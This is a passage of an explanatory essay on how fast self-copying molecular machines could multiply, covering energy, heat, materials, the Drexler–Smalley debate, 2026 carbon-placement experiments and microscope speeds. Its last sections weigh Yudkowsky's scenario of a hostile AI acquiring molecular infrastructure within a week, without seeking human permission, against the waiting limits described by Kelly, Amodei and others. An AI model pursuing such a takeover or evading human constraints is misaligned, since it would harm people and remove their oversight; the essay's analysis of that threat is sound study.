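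The result assumes one square metre of collector per kilogram. Thinner collectors would spread the same mass over a larger area. Freitas considers an extreme case in which airborne specks of machinery multiply using sunlight and the gases in the air. A speck with a radius of one micron has about 375 square metres of cross-section per kilogram. Even if half of its surface collects light at 10% efficiency, in 3 to 15 hours it can gather enough energy to copy itself. A speck a tenth as wide would need 18 to 90 minutes.

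Sunlight would also damage such small machines. Freitas calculates that a speck would need a graphite shield against ultraviolet light to survive long enough to make many copies. With the shield, the smallest workable radius is about 275 nanometres, which gives a replication time of about 46 minutes. Growth would continue until the specks began to shade each other. At about 370 million tonnes worldwide, they would cover the whole sky and could then multiply only at a constant rate.

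Sunlight could in principle support doubling in under an hour, but only for dust spread thinly through the air. Machines that gathered into factories would lose most of that collecting area. Freitas also considers machines that are made from the minerals in rock, spread over all the world's land, and convert sunlight at 30% efficiency. If building each kilogram of machine took 100 megajoules, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.

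Plants and animals are a more concentrated source of energy than sunlight. Each square metre of land carries about ten kilograms of living matter, which would yield about 100 megajoules, ten times what the same area receives in a day of strong sun. That much energy is enough to build only one kilogram of machine, though the living matter contains more than two kilograms of carbon. Freitas concedes that machines living off biomass might run out of energy before carbon.

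### Heat

Most of the energy used in copying becomes heat. In a factory, the problem is piping in enough coolant to remove it. Phoenix's tabletop design would give off about 200 kilowatts, which he proposes to remove with up to two litres a second of coolant containing tiny capsules of ice. The coolant has to pass through channels one micron wide. For a given cooling time, the pressure needed rises with the square of the channel's length, so he divides the factory into eight separately cooled slabs.

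Drexler described the same heat problem in *Engines of Creation*. He imagined a flat sheet of arms that lays down about a hundred layers of atoms a second. The arms would take an hour to build up the thickness of a sheet of paper and more than a year to build a slab a metre thick. Faster arms might build the slab in a day, but the heat from each square metre could then "cook hundreds of steaks simultaneously". He proposed a form of convergent assembly that would release most of the heat away from the site, which would protect the workpiece but not reduce the total heat.

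Freitas calculated the limit on how quickly self-copying machines could consume a planet's living environment, a process called ecophagy and better known as the "grey goo" scenario. His first calculation ignored heat and assumed that the machines were everywhere they needed to be. Starting with one machine that copies itself in 100 seconds, he found that they could convert all the carbon in living things in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. This assumes that every part starts work as soon as it is finished. If each machine had to be complete before it could copy itself, the process would take about three hours.

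He then asked how fast the Earth could radiate the heat away. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the planet can lose more heat only by getting hotter. The table gives his estimates of the shortest possible time for the last doubling, which would produce half of the machines, at different average surface temperatures.

| Average temperature | At 0.1 MJ per kilogram | At 10 MJ per kilogram | At 100 MJ per kilogram |
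|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 14 hours | 2 months | 19 months |
| 27°C | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100°C | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

Water boils at 100°C, and much above that the machines would start to burn their own food. Because of this heat limit, the last doubling takes at least 12 days at 100 megajoules per kilogram, about 10,000 times the machines' replication time of 100 seconds. Freitas estimates that the machines would need about 20 months to finish if they kept the temperature rise to about 4°C. He adds that faster machines would run hotter and so be easier to detect.

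The 20 months is only a rough figure. It matches only the last doubling in his table, and by his own rule the whole period in which heat limits growth lasts about twice as long. But he also applies the 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, although he says the machines could weigh at most 23% of it. Correcting for both would bring the total down to four or five months. His broader result still holds, because a few months is more than a thousand times as long as two hours.

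The heat limit matters mostly near the end. Suppose the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds and warm the planet to an average of no more than 27°C. They could double about 95 times in less than three hours and would then weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. After that, the planet could not lose heat any faster, so production would be constant and each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Freitas estimates that the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

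Machines among leaves and soil could not easily shed their heat into the oceans, because the air around them conducts heat poorly. Freitas calculates that the oceans could absorb the heat from burning the entire biosphere and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. If that heat stayed in the machines and their food, it would warm them by about 5,000°C. The calculation is essentially about heat per square metre, so it applies to a single forest as well as to the planet, apart from whatever heat wind and water carry away.

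A stricter limit applies if the climate has to stay tolerable. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas takes 10<sup>15</sup> watts as a fairly liberal maximum for the heat that all technology could release worldwide, compared with about 10<sup>13</sup> watts in 1998. At a typical power density for nanomachines, this would allow about 100 million tonnes of them to run continuously, or ten kilograms each for ten billion people. If they were all copying themselves every 100 seconds, using a megawatt per kilogram, the limit would be only a million tonnes. Machines could physically exceed this limit, since it is based on how much heat people could safely permit.

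Planetary heat limits would not prevent a small, fast build-up. Freitas's limits apply at tens of millions of tonnes of machines, while a few tonnes would need only a few power stations and somewhere to discharge the heat. At that size, the supply of materials may be a more serious obstacle than heat.

### Materials and transport

Drexler thought that molecular machines could achieve high closure more easily than larger ones because their parts are atoms, which "come ready-made". A self-copying robot of ordinary size would need equipment to make all its own parts, including electronic chips, or else depend on a supplier. He compared this dependence to a rabbit's need for vitamins from its food, which lets it reproduce with less molecular machinery.

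His own example is less self-sufficient than this suggests, because the replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals. A similar design described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* sits in a "special chemical bath". Atoms are plentiful, but the machines need a supply of the right molecules, pure and in a form they can use. If an ordinary chemical plant makes these molecules, the machines can multiply only as fast as the plant produces them, however fast their arms move. To escape that dependence, the machines would have to process raw materials themselves, which takes more machinery and so more time per copy.

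Machines that forage for their own materials would also be slowed by the scarcest element they need. Freitas compares the composition of published designs with that of living things and rocks. Of the eight elements the designs use, sulfur is the hardest to obtain. It makes up between 3.65% and 7.98% of the designs' weight, but only about 0.2% of the human body and 0.05% of the Earth's crust. A machine that had to collect its own sulfur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, or more than an hour instead of 100 seconds. Collecting nitrogen could slow copying by a factor of up to 19.

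Designers could probably avoid much of this delay by choosing other elements, as Freitas says. Phoenix's factory would consist mainly of plain diamond, which needs only carbon and some hydrogen. But even carbon can be scarce in some places. A machine with a one-micron radius that took its materials from air could collect its nitrogen and oxygen in about a second each, but would need almost three and a half hours to gather enough carbon from carbon dioxide.

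Materials also have to reach the machines. One tonne of machines that doubles every 100 seconds takes in at least ten kilograms of material a second. A thousand tonnes would need ten tonnes a second, or one 20-tonne lorryload every two seconds. Each time the stock of machines doubles, the supply rate and the capacity of the roads, pipes or conveyors have to double too.

If the machines spread out to find material instead, their growth slows because those in the middle of a patch use up what is around them, and only those near the edge can go on copying. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* shows that if fixed, hexagonal factories on open ground build copies along their own sides, exponential growth lasts only five generations, because neighbours then block the remaining sides. After that, the number of factories grows with the square of time.

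Mobile machines would meet the same limit later. To double its area in 100 seconds, a circular patch three kilometres in radius would have to spread another 1.2 kilometres in every direction, with its edge moving at about 12 metres a second. Freitas assumes that small flying machines could fly at no more than ten metres a second, roughly the average wind speed. He estimates that at that speed, machines released at a single place would need about 30 days to cover the Earth.

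The machines could cover the Earth much sooner if they started from many places. Freitas estimates six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites and 40 minutes from a million, and concludes that the speed of spreading does not by itself rule out a very fast conversion. He suggests that aircraft could scatter the first machines. This reasonably addresses the problem of distance, but people would first have to make the machines, load the aircraft and fly to thousands of places, all of which would be much slower than molecular processes.

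### Why living things do not keep up their fastest rates

Living things are the only self-copying systems for which biologists have extensive measurements. According to Freitas, the fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes under good conditions. Larger organisms are slower. From data on 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of them only proposals, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* finds a trend of

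*τ* = 1.78 × 10<sup>7</sup> × *M*<sup>1/4</sup> seconds,

where *M* is the mass in kilograms. For a typical bacterium of 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms this gives about 53 minutes, and for a typical insect of 10<sup>−5</sup> kilograms about 12 days.

Drexler's replicator fits this trend fairly well. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> kilograms, for which the trend gives about 20 minutes, close to his 1,000 seconds. The 40-second manipulator would be about nine times as fast as the trend predicts for a living thing of its mass, though none is that small. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says molecular machines could likely be ten to a hundred times faster than biology, though they would need more power for their size. Yet the Merkle-Freitas assembler, which both of the book's authors helped design, is at least a thousand times slower than the biological trend. The comparison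 therefore makes replication in minutes plausible for something very small, but it does not support replication in seconds.

A population does not grow rapidly for long, even if its members can copy themselves rapidly. There are about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria on Earth. A single bacterium doubling every 20 minutes would produce that many descendants in 102 doublings, or 34 hours. About ten hours later, they would outweigh the planet. Bacteria have had billions of years to do this and haven't, so something other than how fast they can copy themselves must control their numbers.

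*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists the conditions for continuous exponential growth. The population needs abundant materials, energy and information, as well as somewhere to put its waste. It also needs room to expand, and its members must not break down or fall to predators too quickly. Growth slows as soon as any one of these fails. The standard model of crowding is the logistic equation,

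d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *r* is the fastest growth rate and *K* is the largest population that the surroundings can support. When *N* is small, the population grows almost exponentially. At half of *K*, each member multiplies at only half its top rate, and at *K* growth stops.

Different limits affect different organisms. A shortage of iron holds back plankton in the open ocean, even though they have plenty of water and light. The numbers of Canadian lynx and snowshoe hares rise and fall together because lynx eat hares. Freitas estimates that living things have a total mass of about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms and produce about a tenth of that in new matter each year. At that rate, the biosphere would take about ten years to double its mass even if nothing died, although some organisms can double theirs in 15 minutes.

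Machines could avoid some of the limits that bacteria face. Whoever controlled a stock of machines could arrange power and materials such as iron in advance, and protect the stock from most natural enemies. It might then grow at close to its top rate until the supplies ran out. After that, further growth would require more power stations, pipes and cooling systems. Unless the machines could build those too, the stock would double only as fast as ordinary construction could extend them.

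## Can such machines be built, and how fast are today's tools?

Scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone could build self-copying molecular machines, and the argument mixes three claims that need different evidence:

- **Atomically precise machines can exist.** Living cells settle this, because enzymes and ribosomes are such machines.
- **Stiff, non-biological ones can exist too.** These would be made of materials such as diamond and would work without water. No organism contains one, so cells are weak evidence for them.
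- **They would reach the speeds and error rates that Drexler calculated.** This could be false even if someone built a stiff machine that worked.

### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute). He argued that the fingers would be too fat, because a machine would have to hold all the atoms around a reaction site to control the reaction, and fingers made of atoms would not fit into so small a space. He also argued that they would be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger would not come off in the right place.

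He concluded that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world". In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle answer that both objections concern mechanosynthesis, not self-replication. They are right, since cells copy themselves without mechanical fingers. But the fast machines in their own designs depend on mechanosynthesis, so the objections still matter for speed.

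*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the four letters in which the two men argued the point. Drexler began by saying that assemblers would have no such fingers. He said a machine would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and bonds to neighbouring atoms would keep each atom in place within its molecule.

Smalley objected to Drexler's comparison with enzymes. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, he wrote, so a machine that relied on them could make only things that are stable in water, which rules out silicon crystals, steel, copper and aluminium. He asked Drexler what chemistry could work without water and still be as selective as an enzyme's.

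Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on solvents and random motion. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. With suitably chosen molecules, he expected the reactions to run millions of times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. He also pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond from solutions and vapours.

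In the final letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The right reaction happens only if the atoms move along a particular path, and a robot arm controls only a few of the many ways they can move. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

His argument about water has not held up well. Manufacturers grow diamond from hot gas, and in a 2004 letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he knew of no scientist willing to endorse the argument. The argument about the short list has held up better. Under that argument, some reactions will work, and only experiments can show how many.

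### The case for soft machines

In his book *Soft Machines* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones accepts that molecular machines are possible. But he thinks it is a mistake to design them as tiny versions of ordinary machinery, because water, thermal motion and surface forces have such large effects at that scale.

By the standard formula for diffusion, a ball ten nanometres across in room-temperature water drifts its own width in about a microsecond. Drexler allows the same time for a complete operation. Small objects also have a lot of surface for their volume. In a solid cube ten nanometres wide, about one atom in seven is on the surface, compared with about one in seven million in a cube a centimetre wide. Surfaces attract each other, so small parts that touch tend to stick.

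Cells use these effects. Random motion delivers their raw materials, surface forces fold their proteins, and their molecular machines work by bending. Jones therefore expects more from soft, wet machines built on biological principles than from stiff ones.

On paper, Drexler's designs solve two of the difficulties by working in a vacuum to avoid water and using stiffness to limit shaking. But bare surfaces are often more reactive in a vacuum than in water, so unwanted sticking remains a problem. The machines would also need a way to take in raw materials without letting in stray molecules. If Jones is right that soft machines are the practical kind, the measured speeds of biological machines are a better guide than Drexler's calculations to how fast an early molecular industry could work.

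### The 2006 review

In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules join into larger structures on their own as random motion brings them together. The study appeared as a chapter of a wider National Research Council review, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee found that self-assembly was already making materials and simple devices. It also found that simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a faulty product rises with the number of parts.

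The committee then chose to examine Drexler's broader proposal. It said that to make large objects, such machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. It accepted that the arguments for these capabilities used established science, but many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments, and the tools to build the machines did not exist. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it.

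The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". This does not rule out the machines. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which proved to be right, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

Two years earlier, Freitas and Merkle had acknowledged in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that not all researchers thought assemblers were possible, and had hoped that a detailed design would settle the matter. The National Research Council instead recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory.

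Some relevant experiments already existed. In 2000, for example, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a microscope tip to take molecules through every step of a simple organic reaction. The committee saw a "vast gulf" between such slow, difficult work and a factory. It estimated that if the smallest features in mass production kept halving about every five years, industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. That estimate was for patterning surfaces, which is much easier than building machines.

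### Attempts with diamond

Freitas and Merkle had by then started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to build with diamond. They planned to place atoms on a diamond surface, then assemble complex structures, and finally run many tools in parallel. They hoped to do all this by 2023 and to see factories on sale by 2030. Almost everything the collaboration published was theory or simulation.

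One of its simulated tools had a problem much like Smalley's sticky fingers. The tool was a small carbon cage that held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms and was meant to leave the pair on a diamond surface. Attaching the pair to the surface was easy, since it released about three electronvolts of energy (an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes about three and a half to break). Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind took about five, which was more than it took to lift the pair back off with the tool. In an early simulation, the tool left the pair in place in only one run out of five, and a version with silicon instead of germanium never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The calculations also suggested that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, which would be a serious risk in a crowded factory.

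Only one experimental group joined the collaboration. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface is so hard to image that they could not have told whether a reaction had worked. They turned to silicon, with more success. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the group's work, describes how they used mechanical force alone to flip a tilted pair of silicon atoms from one position to the other. In hundreds of attempts on the surface's natural pattern, they never flipped one pair without also affecting a neighbour. The collaboration faded in the early 2010s without placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

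Some defenders of Yudkowsky's argument reply that diamond was only an example, and that if it turned out to be unsuitable, an AI could use another material or engineer dangerous bacteria. Dangerous bacteria are a reasonable concern, but they would lack the speed that made molecular manufacturing special. Even the fastest bacteria take minutes to copy themselves, while some proposed stiff machines would, in theory, take seconds.

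### Placing carbon on silicon

In 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported doing on silicon much of what the collaboration had hoped to do on diamond, in work co-written by Freitas and Merkle. The company's instrument is a form of scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface, and a tiny electric current crosses the gap. The current depends so strongly on distance that the microscope can map single atoms. Researchers also use the tip to move atoms, but they rarely know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged.

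The company got around this by turning the arrangement upside down. Identical tool molecules stand on a flat piece of silicon, and the moving part is a silicon chip with a flat end, which serves as the building site. Each tool molecule has three legs, a carbon cage and a germanium atom that holds a pair of carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they place one pair of carbon atoms, in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero:

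1. They start with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen and use pulses of voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms, which leaves two reactive spots.
2. Away from the building site, they use a higher voltage to remove the iodine cap from a tool molecule.
3. They line up the tool with the two spots, switch off the voltage and bring the surfaces together. They then pull back and take an image to see whether anything has changed. If not, they try again, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time.
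4. When the surfaces come close enough, the carbon pair bonds to the silicon. As the tool withdraws, its own bond to the pair breaks and the pair settles across the two spots.
5. They move to a fresh tool molecule, which they use to check the result and make the next placement.

The team made 351 attempts at four kinds of placement and got the intended result in 327 of them, or 93%. The success rate was 97% for placing a second pair beside the first, but only 84% for the last step of an eight-atom pattern. Their largest product was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also added carbon pairs to ones already in place, producing four-atom chains that nobody had reported before.

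Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The two competing bonds have nearly equal calculated strengths, which helps explain this. The pair's bond to the tool takes 5.21 electronvolts to break, and its bond to the surface takes 5.18. When the researchers replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which binds the pair more strongly, and shortened the legs, the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They used it to cut patterns of about ten missing atoms.

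Smalley was therefore right that the tools stick, but chemists can sometimes control which bond breaks by changing one atom in the tool or by preparing the surface. The experiments also show that precise reactions can work without water or an enzyme. But the company has demonstrated only a few reactions on one kind of surface, so the experiments do not show that his list is long. The researchers identify their products by comparing microscope images with simulations. Outsiders cannot easily check the results, because the company hopes to sell the technology and treats the data behind the silicon-removal paper as its intellectual property.

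### Errors and speed

A success rate of 93% is impressive for single-molecule chemistry but very low for manufacturing. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* operations in a row all succeed is

*P* = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each placement has a 93% chance of success, nine in a row would all succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row less than once in a thousand tries. A machine would need an error rate below about 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per placement to have an even chance of making a billion placements without a mistake.

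The perfect record for removing silicon falls far short of demonstrating that. A tool that failed almost 2% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding 163 times in a row. Drexler's figure for errors due to thermal motion is 10<sup>−15</sup> per operation. Confirming it by counting would take about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations without a failure. One arm doing a million operations a second would need 95 years to complete them.

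Correcting mistakes would make these requirements less strict. Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface. Two other groups have used a microscope tip to put single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon, which would repair one common kind of mistake. Alonso Perez and colleagues say that the Nottingham group had tried this and failed. Each correction adds another slow operation.

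The company's papers focus on yields, but the procedure allows a rough estimate of speed. Much of the time is spent taking images. In an older series from Nottingham, an atomic force microscope, which senses forces instead of current, took 62 images in eight hours, or nearly eight minutes per image. If imaging were that slow here, and each placement needed five approaches with an image after each, placing a pair of carbon atoms would take about 40 minutes. That is three atoms an hour, roughly 600 million times slower than the 500,000 atoms a second calculated for a molecular manipulator. Both assumptions are only illustrative, and faster microscopes exist. But even at one image a second, the same procedure would take at least five seconds to place each pair.

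### Automating the microscope

Software could save time by examining each image and deciding what to do next, which a person now has to do. Such automation predates the current wave of machine learning. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe a system from more than a decade ago that assembled atomically perfect structures on its own. Building an atomic memory soon afterwards took many thousands of automated steps.

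More recent systems use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. They have learned to pull single molecules out of a layer, turn a molecule with an electric field and position silver atoms on silver. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025), researchers used the method to slide carbon monoxide molecules across copper. Their software found the molecules, assigned each one a destination, adjusted the microscope's settings as it worked and built an extended lattice that imitates graphene. The researchers say that manual work is slow and that the tip's sensitivity limits the size of what people can make. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites a machine-learning system by Zhu and colleagues that carries out chemical reactions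 on single chosen bonds in molecules on gold.

Most of this success has come from sliding things across a surface, which is much easier than building upwards. Sliding an atom can leave the tip unchanged, but picking up or dropping one changes the tip's shape. The Nottingham group deposited five copper atoms one after another, but calls such a run the exception. Usually a clump of atoms soon comes off the tip instead, though other groups have done better over hundreds of attempts. To count the atoms in a cluster directly, the Nottingham researchers have to put a different molecule on the tip, and they find switching back and forth extremely tedious.

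Software can already prepare some kinds of tip automatically, so tip preparation may become much faster. The group considers how close AI could bring such microscopes to Drexler's factory, and concludes that the software would have to handle everything from recognising what is in an image to choosing the next step. Automation would let a microscope work day and night with fewer mistakes, but it would not make the microscope smaller.

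### Machines made of protein and DNA

Biological machines build much faster than any microscope. A ribosome adding 20 amino acids a second finishes a protein of 300 amino acids, or about 4,500 atoms, in 15 seconds. Roughly one in several thousand of the amino acids it adds is wrong, so most proteins of that size contain no errors.

| Tool | Atoms placed per second | Errors | Size of product |
|---|---|---|---|
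| Carbon placement on silicon (Cowie and colleagues) | about 0.001 (rough estimate) | 7 in 100 placements | 18 atoms |
| Ribosome | about 300 | 1 in several thousand amino acids | thousands of atoms |
| Molecular manipulator (calculated) | 500,000 | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> operations from thermal motion | 10 million atoms, for a copy of itself |

Engineers can modify these machines but cannot yet redesign them freely. The National Research Council described a rotating motor protein that researchers had altered so that zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it. It also noted that a bacterial ribosome, which contains about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA, can assemble itself in a test tube from ready-made parts. In a living cell, other ribosomes have to make those proteins first.

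DNA is easier to design with. In a technique called DNA origami, researchers choose sequences that make the strands fold into a planned shape, such as a box or a flask. One team has used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. Chemists have made a molecular arm that picks up a cargo on one side and sets it down on the other as the acidity of the liquid changes. The arm is slow because the acidity has to change before each stroke, but a test tube can hold trillions of arms that all move together. That is a great advantage over a microscope with a single tip, but the arms all do the same thing. None of these devices can build a copy of itself.

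### How long a microscope would take to copy itself

A tool's size matters as much as its speed when the aim is self-copying. Suppose that a microscope has a mass of 2 kilograms and, for simplicity, consists entirely of carbon. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> atoms, so the microscope contains

(2,000 / 12) × 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> atoms.

If the tool placed ten atoms a second, much faster than the estimate for today's carbon placement, it would need 10<sup>25</sup> seconds to handle its own mass, which is about 300 million billion years, or more than 20 million times the age of the universe. To handle its own mass in a day at that rate, a tool could contain no more than 864,000 atoms.

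However, a microscope would not need to copy itself if it could build one small machine that copies itself. At ten atoms a second, a microscope could place the 10 million atoms of a molecular manipulator in eleven and a half days. At three atoms an hour, it would take about 380 years. If it placed two atoms at a time at today's error rate, it would make about 340,000 mistakes in building the manipulator.

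## How long would an AI need to get the first such machines working?

A self-copying machine can help to build the next one, but the first has to come from slower tools. The time from the start of a project to a large stock of machines is therefore

*T* = *T*<sub>first</sub> + *nτ*,

where *T*<sub>first</sub> is the time needed to get one self-copying system working, *n* is the number of doublings that follow and *τ* is the doubling time.

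Developing the first machine, which takes *T*<sub>first</sub>, could easily take much longer than copying it. Drexler's replicator in a bottle would grow from one machine to a ton of them in less than a day. If the original took a year to develop, growth would account for less than 0.3% of the total time, and machines that copied themselves ten times as fast would save less than a day. Today's instruments might take centuries to place the atoms of a single manipulator, so *T*<sub>first</sub> has to include the time needed to invent better tools.

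### Yudkowsky's one-week estimate

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagines that an AI could acquire rapid infrastructure in about a week. The AI would have commercial laboratories supply a crude first system made of biological molecules, then use it to build better ones.

He presents this route as something he made up, and his confidence in the speed does not depend on it. At a millionfold speed-up, he counts a week as 19,500 years of thought (a million weeks is closer to 19,200), and he supposes that even he would find a better way in that time. He compares the task to breaking into a computer by combining several small weaknesses, with the AI looking for another path if one is blocked.

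Yudkowsky counts the week only from when the AI can solve the protein folding problem, by which he means designing proteins that will do chosen jobs together. The AI system AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but this is easier than designing a set of proteins that work together as a machine.

Laboratory work and deliveries would take up nearly all of the week. Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories boasted of a 72-hour turnaround. At that rate, two consecutive orders would fit in a week, so the estimate assumes that almost nothing fails.

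Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) describes a similar escape, told from the fast thinkers' point of view. Humanity discovers that it lives in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens, and gets molecular machines working in their world three alien days after first making contact. Those three days last half a billion years for the humans, a speed-up of about 60 billion, compared with a million in the chapter. The story helps to explain how a short burst of physical activity could follow long preparation, but it isn't evidence for how long that burst would last.

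### Waiting for the physical world

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues the opposite in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He asks what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, and answers "not much". Thinkism is his name for the belief that thought alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the literature, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

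Kelly (2017) later listed five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI would arrive soon, and said that no evidence supported any of them. The most relevant here is that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Kelly's biological examples support his argument better than molecular machines would. If a cell divides once a day, an experiment on cell division takes at least a day. But two molecules can react in a tiny fraction of a second, and most of the time in an atom-placing experiment is spent on preparing, positioning and imaging, all of which better instruments could speed up. His collider example is more relevant, because the Nottingham team that gave up on diamond needed a better way to see the diamond's surface before they could learn much more.

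A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much such delays matter. Suppose that physical waiting takes up a share *w* of a project and thinking takes up the rest. An AI that thinks *S* times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*S*).

If *w* is 10%, a ten-year project contains one year of waiting and nine years of thinking. An AI that thinks ten times as fast finishes it in 1.9 years, and one that thinks a hundred times as fast takes about 1.1 years. At a million times, the nine years of thinking shrink to less than five minutes, but the project still takes a year. However fast the AI thinks, it can speed up the project at most tenfold. To finish in a week, it would have to cut the waiting to a week, or about 0.2% of the original ten years.

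Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), also expects a gain of about ten. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and his essay imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five things that would limit what all this intelligence could achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to build on the results of earlier ones.
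- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits all slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

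Amodei guesses that such an AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea that it could fit a thousand years of progress into the same period, since many projects could run in parallel. But he is "very skeptical" that it could achieve a hundred years of progress in one year, because each experiment takes a minimum amount of time and some can't start until others finish.

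He bases his figure on how discoveries are made in biology, not on Amdahl's law. He argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in the field, that a small number of people make them, and that many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

Amodei expects that, over time, AI will find ways around some of the limits he describes, for instance by inventing experiments that don't need live animals. He also notes that human constraints would bind only an AI that respected them. The hostile AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would not seek permission, but it would still have to wait for a delivery. A commenter in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, doubts that anyone can be confident the bottlenecks would hold, because AI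 could devote more intellectual labour to them than civilization has yet devoted to any subject.

### Could a better reasoner manage with fewer experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the assumption in Amdahl's law that the waiting is fixed, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They accept that thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes but leaves the hour in the shop, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

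They think a sufficiently good reasoner could also spend less time on experiments. It might find the answer in existing data or think of a quicker test. It could run many unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable test, or build equipment that does experiments faster. It could even skip the test by designing a device that would work under any of its ten best guesses. People already adjust how much they rely on experiments. Software engineers experiment constantly because their mistakes are easy to fix, while the designers of a space probe do far more of their thinking before launch.

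Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. This is good evidence that work can speed up dramatically once the right tools exist. But much of the project's time passed before those tools were ready, and getting a first molecular machine to work would be more like that earlier period.

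In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky considers how much a perfect reasoner could learn from very little data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though not necessarily as its leading hypothesis.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replies that the video would not contain the necessary evidence. Two apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video they fall side by side without visibly drawing together, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish needed purpose-built equipment to measure the attraction, including a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal illustrates the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were generated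 by software that contains no law of gravity.

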